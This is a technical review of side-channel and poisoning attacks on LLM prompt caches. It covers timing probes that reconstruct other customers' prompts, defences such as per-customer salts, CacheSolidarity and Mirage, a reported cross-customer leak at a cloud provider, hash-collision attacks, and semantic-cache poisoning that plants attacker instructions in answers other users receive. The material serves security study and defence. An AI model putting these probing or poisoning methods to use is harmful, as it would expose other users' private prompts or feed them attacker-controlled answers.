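An attacker might have ten guesses for each of 16 unknown tokens, with the right token always among them. If the cache matches token by token, the attacker needs at most 16 × 10 = 160 probes, which take about two seconds at 5,000 requests a minute. If the cache matches only whole blocks and the 16 tokens fill one block, the attacker may have to try $10^{16}$ combinations, which would take almost four million years at the same rate. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) puts the number of combinations at about $10^{83}$ for an attacker with no shortlist and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. It also notes that vLLM version 0.26.0 no longer allows one-token blocks, which would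 allow token-level matching.

Real text is easier to guess than this because some combinations are more likely than others. If the guesser's first choice is right nine times in ten at each position, its best guess for the whole block is right with probability $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%. If its first choice is right half the time, the probability falls to 1 in 65,536. When Song and colleagues raised the minimum match on SGLang from one token to four, the queries per token rose from 215 to 471, far less than multiplying the guesses would suggest. But the share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49.0%, probably because the attack abandoned the harder ones.

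A known template reduces the search much more, since it supplies most of the block. Three unknown tokens with ten candidates each leave 1,000 combinations. Addagada's example is a request for the transactions of an account with an eight-digit number. Trying all $10^8$ possible numbers would take two weeks at 5,000 a minute. If the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch, between $10^4$ and $10^6$ numbers remain, which would take two minutes to three hours. Checking one suspected number takes a single probe, whatever the block size.

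*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) built such a case on a local vLLM server with 16-token blocks. Its imitation medical service had a form with six fields: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and main complaint. The attacker tried every age and gender, then used the values it had found to rank likely diseases, and so on through the form. It estimated how many blocks had matched from the response time. For prompts of 800 tokens, the best estimator got the exact number of matching blocks right 86% of the time and identified the matching fields 97% of the time, provided the fields began at least 16 tokens apart.

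Zheng and colleagues limited the attacker to 5,000 requests a minute for five minutes and a cache of 250,000 tokens. Within those limits, the best method for finding the disease succeeded in 62% of cases, although its reported average time of 348 seconds exceeds the five-minute limit. A different method did best on the complete form, recovering all six fields in 12.5% of cases. Without the limits, the best method recovered the complete form in 49% of cases, after an average of about 500,000 attempts.

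A fine-tuned language model, which had worked well for Wang and colleagues, recovered nothing within the limits. It got no feedback until it had guessed a whole field exactly, whereas the guesser in *OPTILEAK* got feedback after each token.

The prompts most at risk are therefore those built from a template that the attacker can obtain, with a few unknown values from short lists. The search is easiest when those values fall in separate blocks. Where the cache matches single tokens, an attacker may also recover the first sentence or two of a system prompt that opens with stock phrases. A freshly written letter or a passage of original code contains too many unknown tokens per block for this kind of search, and so does a long random password, which no language model can predict.

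### Searching by meaning

A semantic cache matches questions by meaning, so the attacker only has to guess what the victim asked about, not the exact wording. Hits are also easy to recognise, because they take milliseconds, while a new answer can take seconds.

Song and colleagues tested this on a local chatbot with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. The victim asked, in varying words, for help planning a meeting about a named patient with a particular illness. The attacker tried to find out whether anyone had asked about that patient and illness together. The attacker detected 81.4% of such requests with one probe, and 95.4% with five probes chosen to be typical of the request but different from one another.

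The average false alarm rate with five probes was 5.6%, but half the requests in that average were unrelated to patients. When the victim had asked about the same patient with a different illness, the attacker got a false hit 15.2% of the time. So an attacker could learn fairly reliably that somebody had asked about Alice, but less reliably that she has heart disease.

Zheng and colleagues searched for topics without starting from a particular suspicion. They grouped 200,000 legal questions by meaning and sent probes from the centre of each group outwards. The share of test questions they matched ranged from 43% for infringement to 100% for traffic accidents, property disputes, and demolition and resettlement. These percentages measure matches in meaning, not recovered text. (A hit also returns the answer written for the earlier customer, which could reveal more, but both teams relied on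 response time alone.)

A semantic cache also stores the attacker's own questions. Song and colleagues needed 1,000 unrelated requests to clear GPTCache at its default settings. They also found that Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba documented support for semantic caching on their cloud platforms in August 2024, but didn't attack any of those services.

### From research servers to live services

All the reconstructions of unknown prompts described here took place on servers the researchers controlled. The 2024 audit had no reliable success on commercial services.

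Song and colleagues ran one attack through a live service, but it only tested whether the victim had uploaded particular known documents. They built an application that summarised uploaded files using DeepSeek's model, with all users behind one developer account. The victim uploaded documents from a list of 200. The attacker then submitted every document on the list and took any reply that began within two seconds as a sign that the victim had uploaded that document. This identified 89% of the uploaded documents, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The documents were about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, which probably explains why caching made a clear difference to response times here but no detectable difference in the audit, which sent DeepSeek 5,000-token prompts.

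An attacker searching for unknown text has to detect much smaller timing differences. Addagada timed a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100 and found that a cached prefix of 2,119 tokens cut the time to first token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. That is about 0.06 milliseconds per token, or 0.9 milliseconds for a block of 16. Ordinary variation in an internet connection can easily hide differences that small. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the time gap between cache hits and misses disappeared as requests became more frequent, because queueing and batching then accounted for most of the delay.

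The victim's text must also stay in the cache throughout the search. Each probe refreshes the part the attacker has already recovered, but not the rest. PromptPeek checks whether the rest has been discarded by resending an old wrong guess. If the guess no longer matches, the server has discarded it, and has probably discarded the victim's older text as well. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, the attack began to recover less of each prompt once there were more than 200 other users. Each user sent 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request a second, which is a light load for a commercial service.

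The longer a cache keeps prompts, the more guesses an attacker can make. At 5,000 requests a minute, a cache lifetime of five minutes allows 25,000 guesses. The 12 hours that OpenAI now offers at a higher price would allow 3.6 million, enough to try every value of a six-digit number. But an attacker doing this would stand out. Yan and Zhang observe that each probe reveals at most a few bits, so anyone searching for a long secret must send many different continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users don't do.

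Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't link a recovered prompt to the person who sent it. This limitation matters less when the prompt contains a name or account number, or when the attacker knows that only one colleague uses a certain template.

Timing noise no longer matters when the reply includes a cached-token count, as it can for customers who share a cache through a gateway, but the attacker is still limited by how long a match must be. With a minimum like OpenAI's 1,024 tokens, the attacker must already know a long opening of the prompt before any guess can hit. On services that count hits in steps of 128 tokens, the attacker must then guess all the unknown tokens in the next step correctly at once. Even if a coding agent's published instructions provide the opening, the attacker can't recover the user's request after them unless it is short or follows a guessable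 pattern.

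## Can a provider share a cache between customers and hide the hits?

A provider can stop the attacks described so far by never letting one customer reuse text that another customer cached. This gives up part of the cache's savings, so researchers have looked for ways to keep sharing the cache while hiding the hits.

### Separate caches and what they cost

The large providers now keep different customers' caches separate. OpenAI separates them by organisation and by the region in which it processes data. *CacheSolidarity* records that Anthropic, which used to share a cache across an organisation, now shares it only within a workspace. The 2024 audit found that Fireworks shared a cache between unrelated customers, but Fireworks now limits sharing to the account. Its documentation gives timing attacks as the reason, according to Sun and Xiao.

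An operator who runs vLLM can get the same separation by giving each customer a salt. In Addagada's version, the server derives the salt from the customer's identity and a secret key. An attacker can't compute the victim's salt without the server's secret, so sending more probes doesn't help. The extra work is one keyed hash per request. (A salt can't isolate a semantic cache, which looks for nearby embeddings and not for equal hashes. There the operator has to give each customer a separate store of answers.)

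The performance lost by isolating customers' caches depends on how much their prompts overlap. *CacheSolidarity* tested this with ten users on a server running Llama 2 13B. Isolation barely affected performance when users repeated only their own prompts, but the isolated cache never produced a hit when they repeated only each other's. Real traffic lies between these extremes. Earlier measurements cited in *CacheSolidarity* found shared prefixes in 9% to 60% of requests from the same user, and in up to 30% across users.

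The time saved by sharing a cache also depends on load. Yan and Zhang gave 64 customers the same long prefix on a Llama 3 8B server. At 8 requests a second, the first token took 88 milliseconds with separate caches and 86 with a shared one. At 16 requests a second, near the server's capacity, it took 1,858 milliseconds with separate caches and 542 with a shared one. With separate caches, the server had to process the same prefix again for every customer, and the extra work filled its queue.

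### Sharing until a second customer appears

*CacheSolidarity* lets customers share a cached text until it detects two of them using that text. The system records which customer first stored each block and adds a flag, initially unset.

Suppose Alice sends a customer-support template followed by her name, and Bob then sends the same template with his own name. Bob's request reuses the template's blocks, which Alice owns, and the system flags the last block he reused. Carol sends the template followed by a guess at Alice's name. Her request can reuse blocks up to the flag, but the engine recomputes everything after it, so a right guess takes as long as a wrong one. Alice can still reuse all her own blocks.

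The paper proves that an attacker can learn nothing about other people's data from hits and misses, with two exceptions. The first is a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to carry a flag. The second is a correct guess made before anyone has triggered the flag, because that guess hits. In four sets of real prompts, between 0.01% and 1.35% had a secret in the first block, and a simulated attacker guessed between 1.5% and 5% of prompts on the first attempt. Overall, the design protected about 96% of the prompts.

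SafeKV, an earlier system that finds sensitive text with classifiers and isolates only that text, protected 97% in the same test. It missed secrets in unusual wording, such as an email address spelled out in words. It also had to run a second language model to check doubtful prompts. That check took 1.8 seconds on average, while *CacheSolidarity* added 0.007 milliseconds to each request. Compared with full isolation, *CacheSolidarity* reused up to 70% more cached text and cut latency by up to 30%. Averaged over the test workloads, it stayed within 5% to 10% of an unprotected cache.

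To save more computation, *CacheSolidarity* can switch off its protection when the server is so busy that cache hits and misses take about the same time. The operator sets how close the two times must be.

### Making a hit look like a miss

Gu and colleagues suggested delaying the reply to a cache hit until a miss would have finished. The customer no longer gets a faster reply, but the provider still saves computing time, which it can use for other requests.

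Mirage, which Yan and Zhang built into SGLang, applies such delays only when it detects signs of a search. The provider marks prefixes that private text may follow, such as the opening of a medical form. Mirage keeps a score for each customer and marked prefix. Each new continuation adds 1 to the score, which otherwise decays by 0.5% a second. Mirage delays the customer's replies under that prefix only while the score is above 1. A second new continuation soon after the first brings the score to nearly 2 and starts the delays. Without new continuations, a score of 2 takes 138 seconds to fall back to 1.

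If the first token of a delayed reply is ready after $t$ seconds, Mirage sends it after

$$\max(t,\,Q)$$

seconds, where $Q$ is 20% above the 97th percentile of recent misses for prompts of that length. It shifts all later tokens by the same amount, because a backlog released in a burst would give the delay away. When several replies under the same prefix are waiting, Mirage releases them in random order, which stops an attacker from reading the order of replies as PromptPeek does.

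The guarantee concerns one delayed reply at a time. Let $\delta$ be the greatest advantage that any test of the reply's timing can achieve. An attacker who gets $N$ undelayed probes and wants to learn a secret of $H$ bits without error then needs at least about

$$N+\frac{H-N}{\delta}$$

probes. Yan and Zhang put $\delta$ at about 0.06 after training a classifier to tell padded hits from misses. A random six-digit number holds about 20 bits, so with one undelayed probe the minimum is about 318. This bound is loose, since an attacker who can test only one number at a time would need about 500,000 attempts on average even without Mirage. The estimate of $\delta$ is also a minimum, because a better classifier might find more. On a 14-billion-parameter model, classifiers given the timing of the whole reply ranked a hit ahead of a miss in up to 63% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

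The measurements are stronger evidence than the bound. Yan and Zhang ran three published attacks on three models. The best attack succeeded 92.4% of the time without a defence, and none succeeded more than 0.4% of the time with Mirage. With Mirage, public prompts took 55.2 milliseconds to the first token, compared with 54.4 on an unprotected server. A customer's first request under a marked prefix took 150 milliseconds, and a delayed one took 418. At 24 requests a second, the server handled about 1.6 times as much traffic as one with separate caches.

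These results depend on whether Mirage keeps one score for all customers or separate scores. With one shared score, it flagged ordinary use of a popular prefix as an attack and delayed 93% of legitimate requests. Separate scores removed those delays in a simulation, but each of an attacker's accounts would then seem to get its own undelayed probe, and one is enough to test whether a known text is in the cache. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that the first probe can leak, since they aim to stop attackers from reconstructing unknown text. A provider can set Mirage to delay the first request too, but then every ordinary customer who uses a marked prefix waits about 417 milliseconds.

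### Where the saved time goes

Both designs base their safety criterion on what an attacker can learn from the probe alone. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao looked at the requests queued behind the probe. Engines fill each step from the queue in order of arrival, so when the probe hits the cache, those requests are processed sooner.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a 1,024-token text is in the cache of an idle server with a budget of 2,048 tokens per step. The attacker sends four requests a few milliseconds apart, each asking for one token of output. The first contains 4,096 new tokens, which fill two steps and make the other requests wait. The second is the probe, which consists of the text and 48 new tokens. The last two are "listeners", A with 2,000 new tokens and B with 2,048.

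| Step | If the text is cached | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Filler, 2,048 tokens in each | The same |
| 3 | Probe 48, A 2,000. **A finishes** | Probe 1,072, A 976 |
| 4 | B 2,048. **B finishes** | A 1,024, B 1,024. **A finishes** |
| 5 | | B 1,024. **B finishes** |

Both listeners finish one step earlier if the text is cached, although neither contains any of that text. On an L40S graphics processor running Llama 3.1 8B under vLLM, listener A's reply came about 153 milliseconds after the filler's when the text was cached and 304 to 309 milliseconds after the filler's when it wasn't. The attacker's advantage was between 0.985 and 0.989.

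The same method works for a single 16-token block. On a miss, the probe takes up 16 more tokens of step 3, so the last 16 tokens of listener A wait for step 4. A hit saves only about a millisecond of work, but it lets listener A finish a whole step earlier. In tests with a 16-token hit, the probe's own response time gave an advantage of 0.07, while the listeners gave 0.987.

The attacker doesn't need to fit its requests to the steps so exactly. When Sun and Xiao put 16 listeners of 256 tokens each behind a probe with a 1,024-token hit, every listener finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, because each waiting request gets the full saving rather than a share of it.

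### Reading the queue on a busy server

Other customers' requests also take up room in each step, so an attacker on a busy server has to measure how much is left. The attacker sends a row of short listeners before the probe and another row after it. Listeners that finish in the same step get their replies together, so the first row shows how many of the attacker's tokens fit into a step, and the second shows whether the probe took as much room as a cache miss would.

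Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure service on one vLLM server. At loads up to half the server's capacity, a single reading detected texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. Their first design had scored between 0.50 and 0.94 on the 256-token texts because it lacked a filler request at the end, so they added one and ran the new design twice. At a quarter and half of capacity, the probe's own response time gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text.

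When the attacker answered "cached" only after a clear reading, it gave a false alarm in 1 of the 782 trials in which the text was not in the cache. If 1 in 100 candidate texts were cached, at least 62% of its "cached" answers would be right, even at the highest false-alarm rate that is plausible given those trials.

In another test, a victim asked questions of a system that looks up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles and adds them to the prompt. The attacker knew when the victim asked each question and tried to identify which of four passages the system had put first. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% on a server at half capacity. So even a cache that shares only public documents can reveal what somebody is asking about.

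The attack has practical limits. One reading of a 1,024-token text takes 52 requests, and the attacker should send nearly all of them within about 76 milliseconds, before someone else's request arrives. If the provider enforces its rate limits every second, the attacker needs either an allowance of about 3,000 requests a minute or several accounts. At three quarters of capacity, the attacker's advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because other traffic had pushed the victim's text out of the cache. With four servers and a router that ignored their caches, a single probe for a 1,024-token text had an advantage of at most 0.11, because it usually went to the wrong server. On a graphics processor for which vLLM sets a budget of 8,192 tokens, the best advantage for a 1,024-token text was 0.45. Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, so nobody outside the companies that run such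 services knows how well the attack would work on them.

### How the defences fare

Sun and Xiao assumed a perfect version of the defences that delay hits, in which the probe's own reply reveals nothing. The attacker still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang, because the attack uses the listeners and doesn't need that reply.

Adding a random delay to every reply does blur the listeners, but the attacker can average over many of them. Suppose the delays follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a hit moves the listeners by $s$, and the attacker puts $k$ listeners on each side of the probe. Ignoring small variations in the engine's own speed, its advantage is at least

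$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2\sigma^2/k}}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Addagada's simulation used delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which were enough to hide a gap of 45 milliseconds between one hit and one miss. Against a full step of 156 milliseconds, they leave an attacker with one listener on each side an advantage of at least 0.994. Sun and Xiao also added random delays to recorded timings from an idle server. The delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply before the advantage fell to 0.1, and at that point customers would be better off without a cache.

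*CacheSolidarity* serves the first hit by a second customer in full, as its paper says, and the listeners detected that hit with an advantage of 0.98. The flags also leaked. If the attacker stores a text and the victim then sends the beginning of it, the flag marks where the two texts stop matching, and a probe from the attacker's other account can reuse blocks only up to that point. Sun and Xiao read the flags this way with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, after fixing a fault in the public code that left old flags on reused blocks.

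They kept the protection on throughout because the public code lacks the part that switches it off on a busy server. That part would probably make matters worse. It compares the response times of the hits and misses themselves, which were hard to tell apart in the same conditions where the listeners still detected almost every hit.

Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, which appeared in the same month. Mirage's guarantee does not cover the requests behind a hit, because its proof deals with the timing of the delayed reply. Its random release order protects only replies under the same marked prefix. Mirage keeps its throughput by letting the engine run at full speed, so requests behind a hit should move forward just as they do without it. Listeners made of new, unrelated text would normally fall outside the marked prefix, so Mirage would not delay their replies. The result for a perfectly hidden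 probe therefore probably applies to Mirage too. If a provider marked its whole service as private, Mirage would also delay the replies to many of the listeners, and nobody has measured what an attacker could still learn.

Mirage does better against the recovery of unknown text, which it was designed to prevent. Sun and Xiao's attack confirms a text that the attacker already has. On a busy server, they tested it on hits of 256 tokens or more and calculated that it could not detect hits shorter than about 34 tokens on that hardware, which is too coarse for guessing a prompt one 16-token block at a time. But on an idle server, four requests are enough to test one block, so an attacker with a known template could work through a list of account numbers. Mirage's delays probably wouldn't stop this, but it would still count the many continuations under one prefix, so an operator who looked at the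 scores could notice the search.

### A limit on every design

Sun and Xiao also proved that no design can hide cache hits completely and still let customers benefit from each other's text. An attacker in a customer's place can measure any benefit that the customer can notice.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the greatest advantage that an attacker within the rate limits can have when it tests whether one account has sent a particular text. Suppose $k$ other accounts hold a text that customer $b$ also uses. Now replace the text with random tokens in the requests of one of those accounts. By the definition of $\varepsilon$, the probability of anything $b$ might observe changes by at most $\varepsilon$. After $k$ such replacements nobody else has the text, so $b$ gains nothing from sharing it, and the total change is at most $k\varepsilon$. If $b$'s benefit $U$ can vary over a range of size $R$, then

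$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{shared}}]-\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{not shared}}]\ \le\ R\,k\,\varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose the benefit is time saved, with a ten-second timeout, so $R=10$. If three other accounts hold a document and the provider allows $\varepsilon=0.01$, sharing can save $b$ at most 0.3 seconds on average. If $\varepsilon=0$, it saves nothing. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a text that 100 accounts hold, the bound allows a saving of the full ten seconds, so it does little to limit sharing of very popular text and matters most for text that only a few accounts hold.

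The proof assumes that $b$ stays within the rate limits that define the attacker. The accounts that share text must have fixed output lengths, and their later requests may depend on when replies arrive but not on what the replies contain. The value of $\varepsilon$ has to hold in every situation, including on an idle server. Sun and Xiao exclude mixture-of-experts models from their theorems because the time these models take for each step depends on the text, although their attack worked on one such model. They also leave open whether a provider could pass the benefit on to customers above the rate limits and hide it from everyone else.

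### What it takes to leak nothing

Sun and Xiao describe a design with $\varepsilon=0$. The provider runs a copy of its scheduler alongside the real engine. The copy treats every hit on another customer's text as a miss, and it only plans steps without running the model. Each planned step lasts a fixed time, long enough to do all the planned work. The real engine skips the cached part, waits until the planned step ends, and releases replies, errors and bills at the planned times.

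This works on a single server if its timers are exact, every real step finishes within its planned time, and no customer's output depends on what else is in the batch. vLLM 0.26 does not guarantee the last condition. Customers get the same service as with separate caches. The provider gets idle time on its graphics processors, which it can use to save energy or run its own background work, as long as that never delays a reply.

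The waiting also reduces capacity, because the provider can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. If it can predict a step of 156 milliseconds to within 0.13%, it has to add about 0.2 milliseconds to every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. A hit on 1,024 tokens saves 68 milliseconds once. If every step might contain a hit, the added waiting cancels that saving after about 340 steps, or 50 seconds. With a prediction error of 16%, this takes less than half a second.

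Small timing errors make hits detectable again. When Sun and Xiao ran the model's main calculations on a fixed schedule with a margin of 2%, an attacker could still have had an advantage of 0.55. The idle time after a hit let the graphics processor run faster, so it missed fewer deadlines.

Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another. A provider that shares text between groups should make that sharing optional and say what it leaks.

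Addagada's proposal to add the salt later in the prompt fits that advice. All customers share the blocks of a common template, and the salt enters at the first block that contains private text. For a 2,000-token template followed by 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates that the first token would take 41 milliseconds, compared with 33 when everything is cached and 150 when nothing is. That would keep 93% of the benefit of full sharing, but with a 1,500-token template the share falls to 63%. These figures are calculations, because vLLM can so far add a salt only at the start of a prompt. An attacker could still learn that somebody is using the template, which a provider might accept for published instructions but not for a company's confidential ones. The operator would also have to decide where the private text begins in each template.

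## Can a caching fault put one customer's content in another's answer?

The attacks described so far reveal other people's text indirectly, through delays and token counts. A cache fault can do worse and put that text into somebody else's answer. This happened between August 27 and September 9, 2026, on Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running open models, when 155 answers from the model GLM-5.3 contained data from requests that other customers had recently sent to it. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a wrong setting that triggered a bug in SGLang.

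### How a rejected prompt got an answer

Cloudflare ran GLM-5.3 with prefill and decode on separate machines. The prefill machine processes the prompt and copies the resulting keys and values into memory that the decode machine has reserved for them. The engine divides this memory into pages. When a request ends, the engine marks its pages as free but doesn't erase them, and the next request writes over them. Engines commonly skip the erasing to save time, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*. Skipping it is safe as long as every request fills its pages before reading them.

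The wrong setting was the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once. Cloudflare set it to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache pool on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this before launch but expected SGLang to refuse prompts too long for the pool with an error.

Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, which describes how the company fits such models into memory, suggests why the shortage arose on the prefill side. Cloudflare stores the cache at 16 bits per number on prefill machines and 8 bits on decode machines, so each token takes twice the space on prefill machines. For the earlier model GLM 5.2, it also shrank the weights from 705 to 421 gigabytes, but only for decode. If it set up GLM-5.3 the same way, the prefill machines had to hold larger weights and more cache data per token than the decode machines.

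SGLang did reject the long prompts, but it then lost track of the rejection. Take a prompt of 704,000 tokens, and suppose that a page holds 64:

1. The decode machine reserves 11,000 pages for the prompt.
2. The prefill machine finds the prompt too long, marks the request as rejected and puts a one-token placeholder in its place.
3. A later check tests whether the request has finished, but not whether SGLang has rejected it, so the request carries on.
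4. The prefill machine writes one page.
5. The decode machine reads all 11,000, and 10,999 of them still hold whatever earlier requests left there.

Keys and values aren't labelled with their owner, so the model treated the leftover ones as its prompt and wrote a fluent answer based on other people's text. The customer received the answer with status code 200, which normally indicates success.

Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) explains that Cloudflare's tests before launch missed the fault because they checked status codes and streaming but not whether the answers were correct. A test that put an unusual phrase in a very long prompt and asked the model to repeat it would probably have exposed the fault immediately. Another SGLang user had reported the same bug on July 6, but as garbled output. On a server with only one user, the leftovers come from that user's own requests,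 so the bug looks like a quality problem.

Erasing each page before reuse would have prevented the leak, although the answers would still have been useless. A chip that writes 2 terabytes a second can overwrite 50 gigabytes in 25 milliseconds, but the engine would have to fit that work between other requests every time it reused a page, to guard against a fault that should never occur.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug deliberately, and the affected requests looked like ordinary work with long documents. An attacker who knew about the bug would have needed only a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens, with no guesswork or timing measurements, but couldn't have chosen whose text came back.

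### The response

Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak late on September 8 through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The next day, Cloudflare declared an incident and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40, with the setting corrected and the engine patched.

Customers who checked the service's status that day saw only a notice about "increased errors" with GLM 5.3. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026) reproduces the notice. Cloudflare published the full account almost seven weeks later, on October 26, and did not say whether it had contacted the affected customers.

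The prefill pool now holds about 2.04 million tokens, roughly twice the context window. SGLang rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines, and Cloudflare compares the pool with the context window before it launches a model.

Cloudflare had already built a safeguard against mix-ups in the shared cache, which it described in *Smaller, faster, safer*. Each page has a tag that changes whenever the engine gives the page to a new request. The server records which pages and tags each request expects, checks them just before the request reads, and aborts the request if they don't match. In Cloudflare's tests this reduced throughput by less than 1%. Cloudflare switches the check on separately for each deployment. It probably wouldn't have stopped this leak, because the request read pages that did belong to it but hadn't been filled, so the tags would have matched.

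### Writes that arrive too late

SGLang's developers published their own account, *SGLang security update: improving request isolation*, on the same day. Cornelißen reports that it describes a class of faults in which one request's data ends up in memory that now belongs to another request. The developers call this a "distributed use-after-free", after the programming error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

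Suppose Alice's request reserves pages 10 to 19 on the decode machine. The prefill machine starts copying her keys and values into them without involving the decode machine's processor. Alice then cancels. The decode machine frees the pages and gives page 17 to Bob, but the prefill machine is still copying and writes part of Alice's prompt over Bob's. Bob's answer now depends on Alice's text and may repeat some of it or be wrong.

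At Cloudflare, a request read data that an earlier one had left behind. With a late write, the earlier request's data arrives after the page has been reassigned to a new request, so erasing the page when it is reassigned wouldn't help. The decode machine would have to keep the pages reserved until it received confirmation that the prefill machine had stopped writing.

Default configurations had this weakness from the 0.4 series of early 2025 onwards if they ran prefill and decode on separate servers and moved the cache with the Mooncake, NIXL or MORI transfer system. A single server that makes no such transfers is not affected. Version 0.5.21 protects Mooncake and NIXL installations by default, while MORI installations need version 0.5.22, released on October 19. A few fixes came only in 0.5.23, and older branches get no fixes.

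SGLang can also compare a checksum, a short number computed from the transferred cache, when the data reaches the decode machine. This check is off by default because it takes extra time. It doesn't yet work for every model design, and it can't detect a write that arrives after the comparison.

On December 4, LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) introduced a version with clearer rules for compatibility and upgrades. According to PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), the server now refuses some settings that version 0.5 warned about, adjusted or ignored. Operators should still compare the size of the cache pool, shown in the start-up log, with the context window, which Cloudflare did not do. Cornelißen advises repeating this check after any change to the weights, the quantisation or the way the model is split across chips.

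### Two prompts with the same cache key

A prompt cache can also return the wrong content even when its memory is intact. The engine finds stored blocks by their hashes, so if two different blocks have the same hash, it can use one in place of the other.

A hash collision is very unlikely to happen by chance. With 64-bit hashes and 10 million blocks in the cache, the probability that any two collide is about 3 in a million. The danger is that somebody constructs a collision on purpose. vLLM's developers published a security advisory about this, CVE-2025-25183, in February 2025.

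vLLM computed its chain of block hashes with the hash function built into the Python programming language. Python's designers meant that function for quick look-ups, not for security. For a list of whole numbers it involves no secret, so anyone can compute it. The first block has no previous hash to include, so vLLM put Python's empty value, None, in its place. Before Python 3.12, the hash of None usually varied from one run of the program to the next, which gave some accidental protection. From version 3.12 it is a fixed number, and an attacker could calculate the hash of any first block at home.

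Python mixes the numbers in one at a time, and each step can be run backwards. That makes it much easier to construct a collision than to find one by trial and error. Suppose the attacker knows the victim's first 16 tokens, and therefore their hash. The attacker writes 12 tokens of its own and leaves the last four open. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the first two open positions allow about 16 billion combinations, and so do the last two. The attacker computes forwards from its own text through every choice of the first pair, and backwards from the victim's hash through every choice of the last pair. Any value that appears in both lists gives a block with the victim's hash. Since $128{,}000^4/2^{64}\approx 15$, there should be about 15 such blocks. Trial and error would take about $2\times 10^{19}$ attempts for each one. (This is a calculation from the design of the hash function, and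 the advisory reports no working attack.)

The attacker then sends the block, followed by the rest of the victim's known opening. Each later hash depends on the earlier text only through the previous block's hash, so the later hashes also match the victim's. When the victim sends the real prompt, the engine reuses keys and values it computed from the attacker's version.

The victim would receive an answer to a prompt that nobody had written in that form, though the victim's logs would show the correct prompt. If the first block of a pharmacy's instructions tells the model never to recommend a dose, the model could answer as if that rule weren't there. Gibberish from the attacker would remove the rule as well as readable text would.

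An attacker would have to know the exact opening, share the victim's cache and get the false block stored before the real one. The advisory rates the severity as low. Version 0.7.2 replaced None at the start of the chain with a new value that Python chooses each time the program starts. vLLM later changed its default to SHA-256, a cryptographic hash for which nobody knows how to construct collisions. A secret salt for each customer adds protection.

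A strong hash doesn't help if the engine leaves something important out of what it hashes. VulDB's *Submit #831438*, a user's report about SGLang 0.5.11, describes this problem in the cache for images and other media. The key left out the data's shape and number format, as well as the customer's identity. An image is stored as a list of numbers, and the same list can describe a wide picture or a tall one, so two different images could in principle have the same key. The user called this cache poisoning, but the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-10775*, lists the effect as denial of service and says that an attack would be difficult and would need local access to the machine. The report is therefore weak evidence that a remote customer could change someone else's answer.

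### Planting an answer in a semantic cache

A semantic cache is much easier to poison, because it is meant to treat different questions as the same. A new question $x$ gets the stored answer to $x^*$ when their embeddings, $e(x)$ and $e(x^*)$, satisfy

$$\cos\bigl(e(x),e(x^*)\bigr)\ \ge\ \tau.$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The operator chooses the threshold $\tau$.

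According to *LaCache*, the attacker's text $x^*$ must make the model produce the harmful answer and must match the victim's question $x$ in the cache. For example, an attacker might expect customers of a bank's chatbot to ask how to reset a password. The attacker takes that question, adds an instruction to direct people to a certain web address, rewords the text until its embedding is close to that of the plain question, and sends it. The model follows the instruction and the service stores the answer. The next customer who asks how to reset a password gets the attacker's address.

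The model never sees that customer's question, so its safety training can't help at that point. One stored answer can reach everyone who asks something similar until the entry expires. This gives the attacker control over the answers other customers receive, not just knowledge of what they asked, as in the timing attacks on semantic caches.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) tested this with CacheAttack, a program that searches for matching texts automatically, without access to the service's internals. Its hit rate when hijacking answers was 86%. Texts that worked against one embedding model tended to work against others, so an attacker doesn't have to know which one the service uses. CacheAttack also made an AI agent misbehave, which is more serious than a false answer because an agent may act on the stored text before anyone reads it.

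The paper explains the weakness by treating the embedding as a fuzzy hash. In a cryptographic hash, changing one letter changes about half the bits of the result, which is why collisions are hard to find. A semantic cache needs small changes in wording to move the embedding only slightly, because otherwise it would never match a paraphrase.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising $\tau$ makes the attacker's job harder, but it also turns away honest paraphrases. A simplified model shows how the two are connected. Suppose the victim's question points in one direction and the attacker's instruction in another, at right angles to it, and the combined text is the question plus $a$ times the instruction. Its similarity to the question is then

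$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}.$$

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the largest $a$ at which the attack works from 0.48 to 0.33. The attacker then has to make the instruction about a third less prominent, perhaps by shortening it or repeating the question. The same limits apply to an honest paraphrase, which also differs from the stored question in some direction. The cache measures only the size of the difference, so it cannot distinguish a change of wording from a hidden instruction.

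Wrong matches also occur without an attacker. A service that tightens the threshold will make fewer of them, but it will run the model more often.

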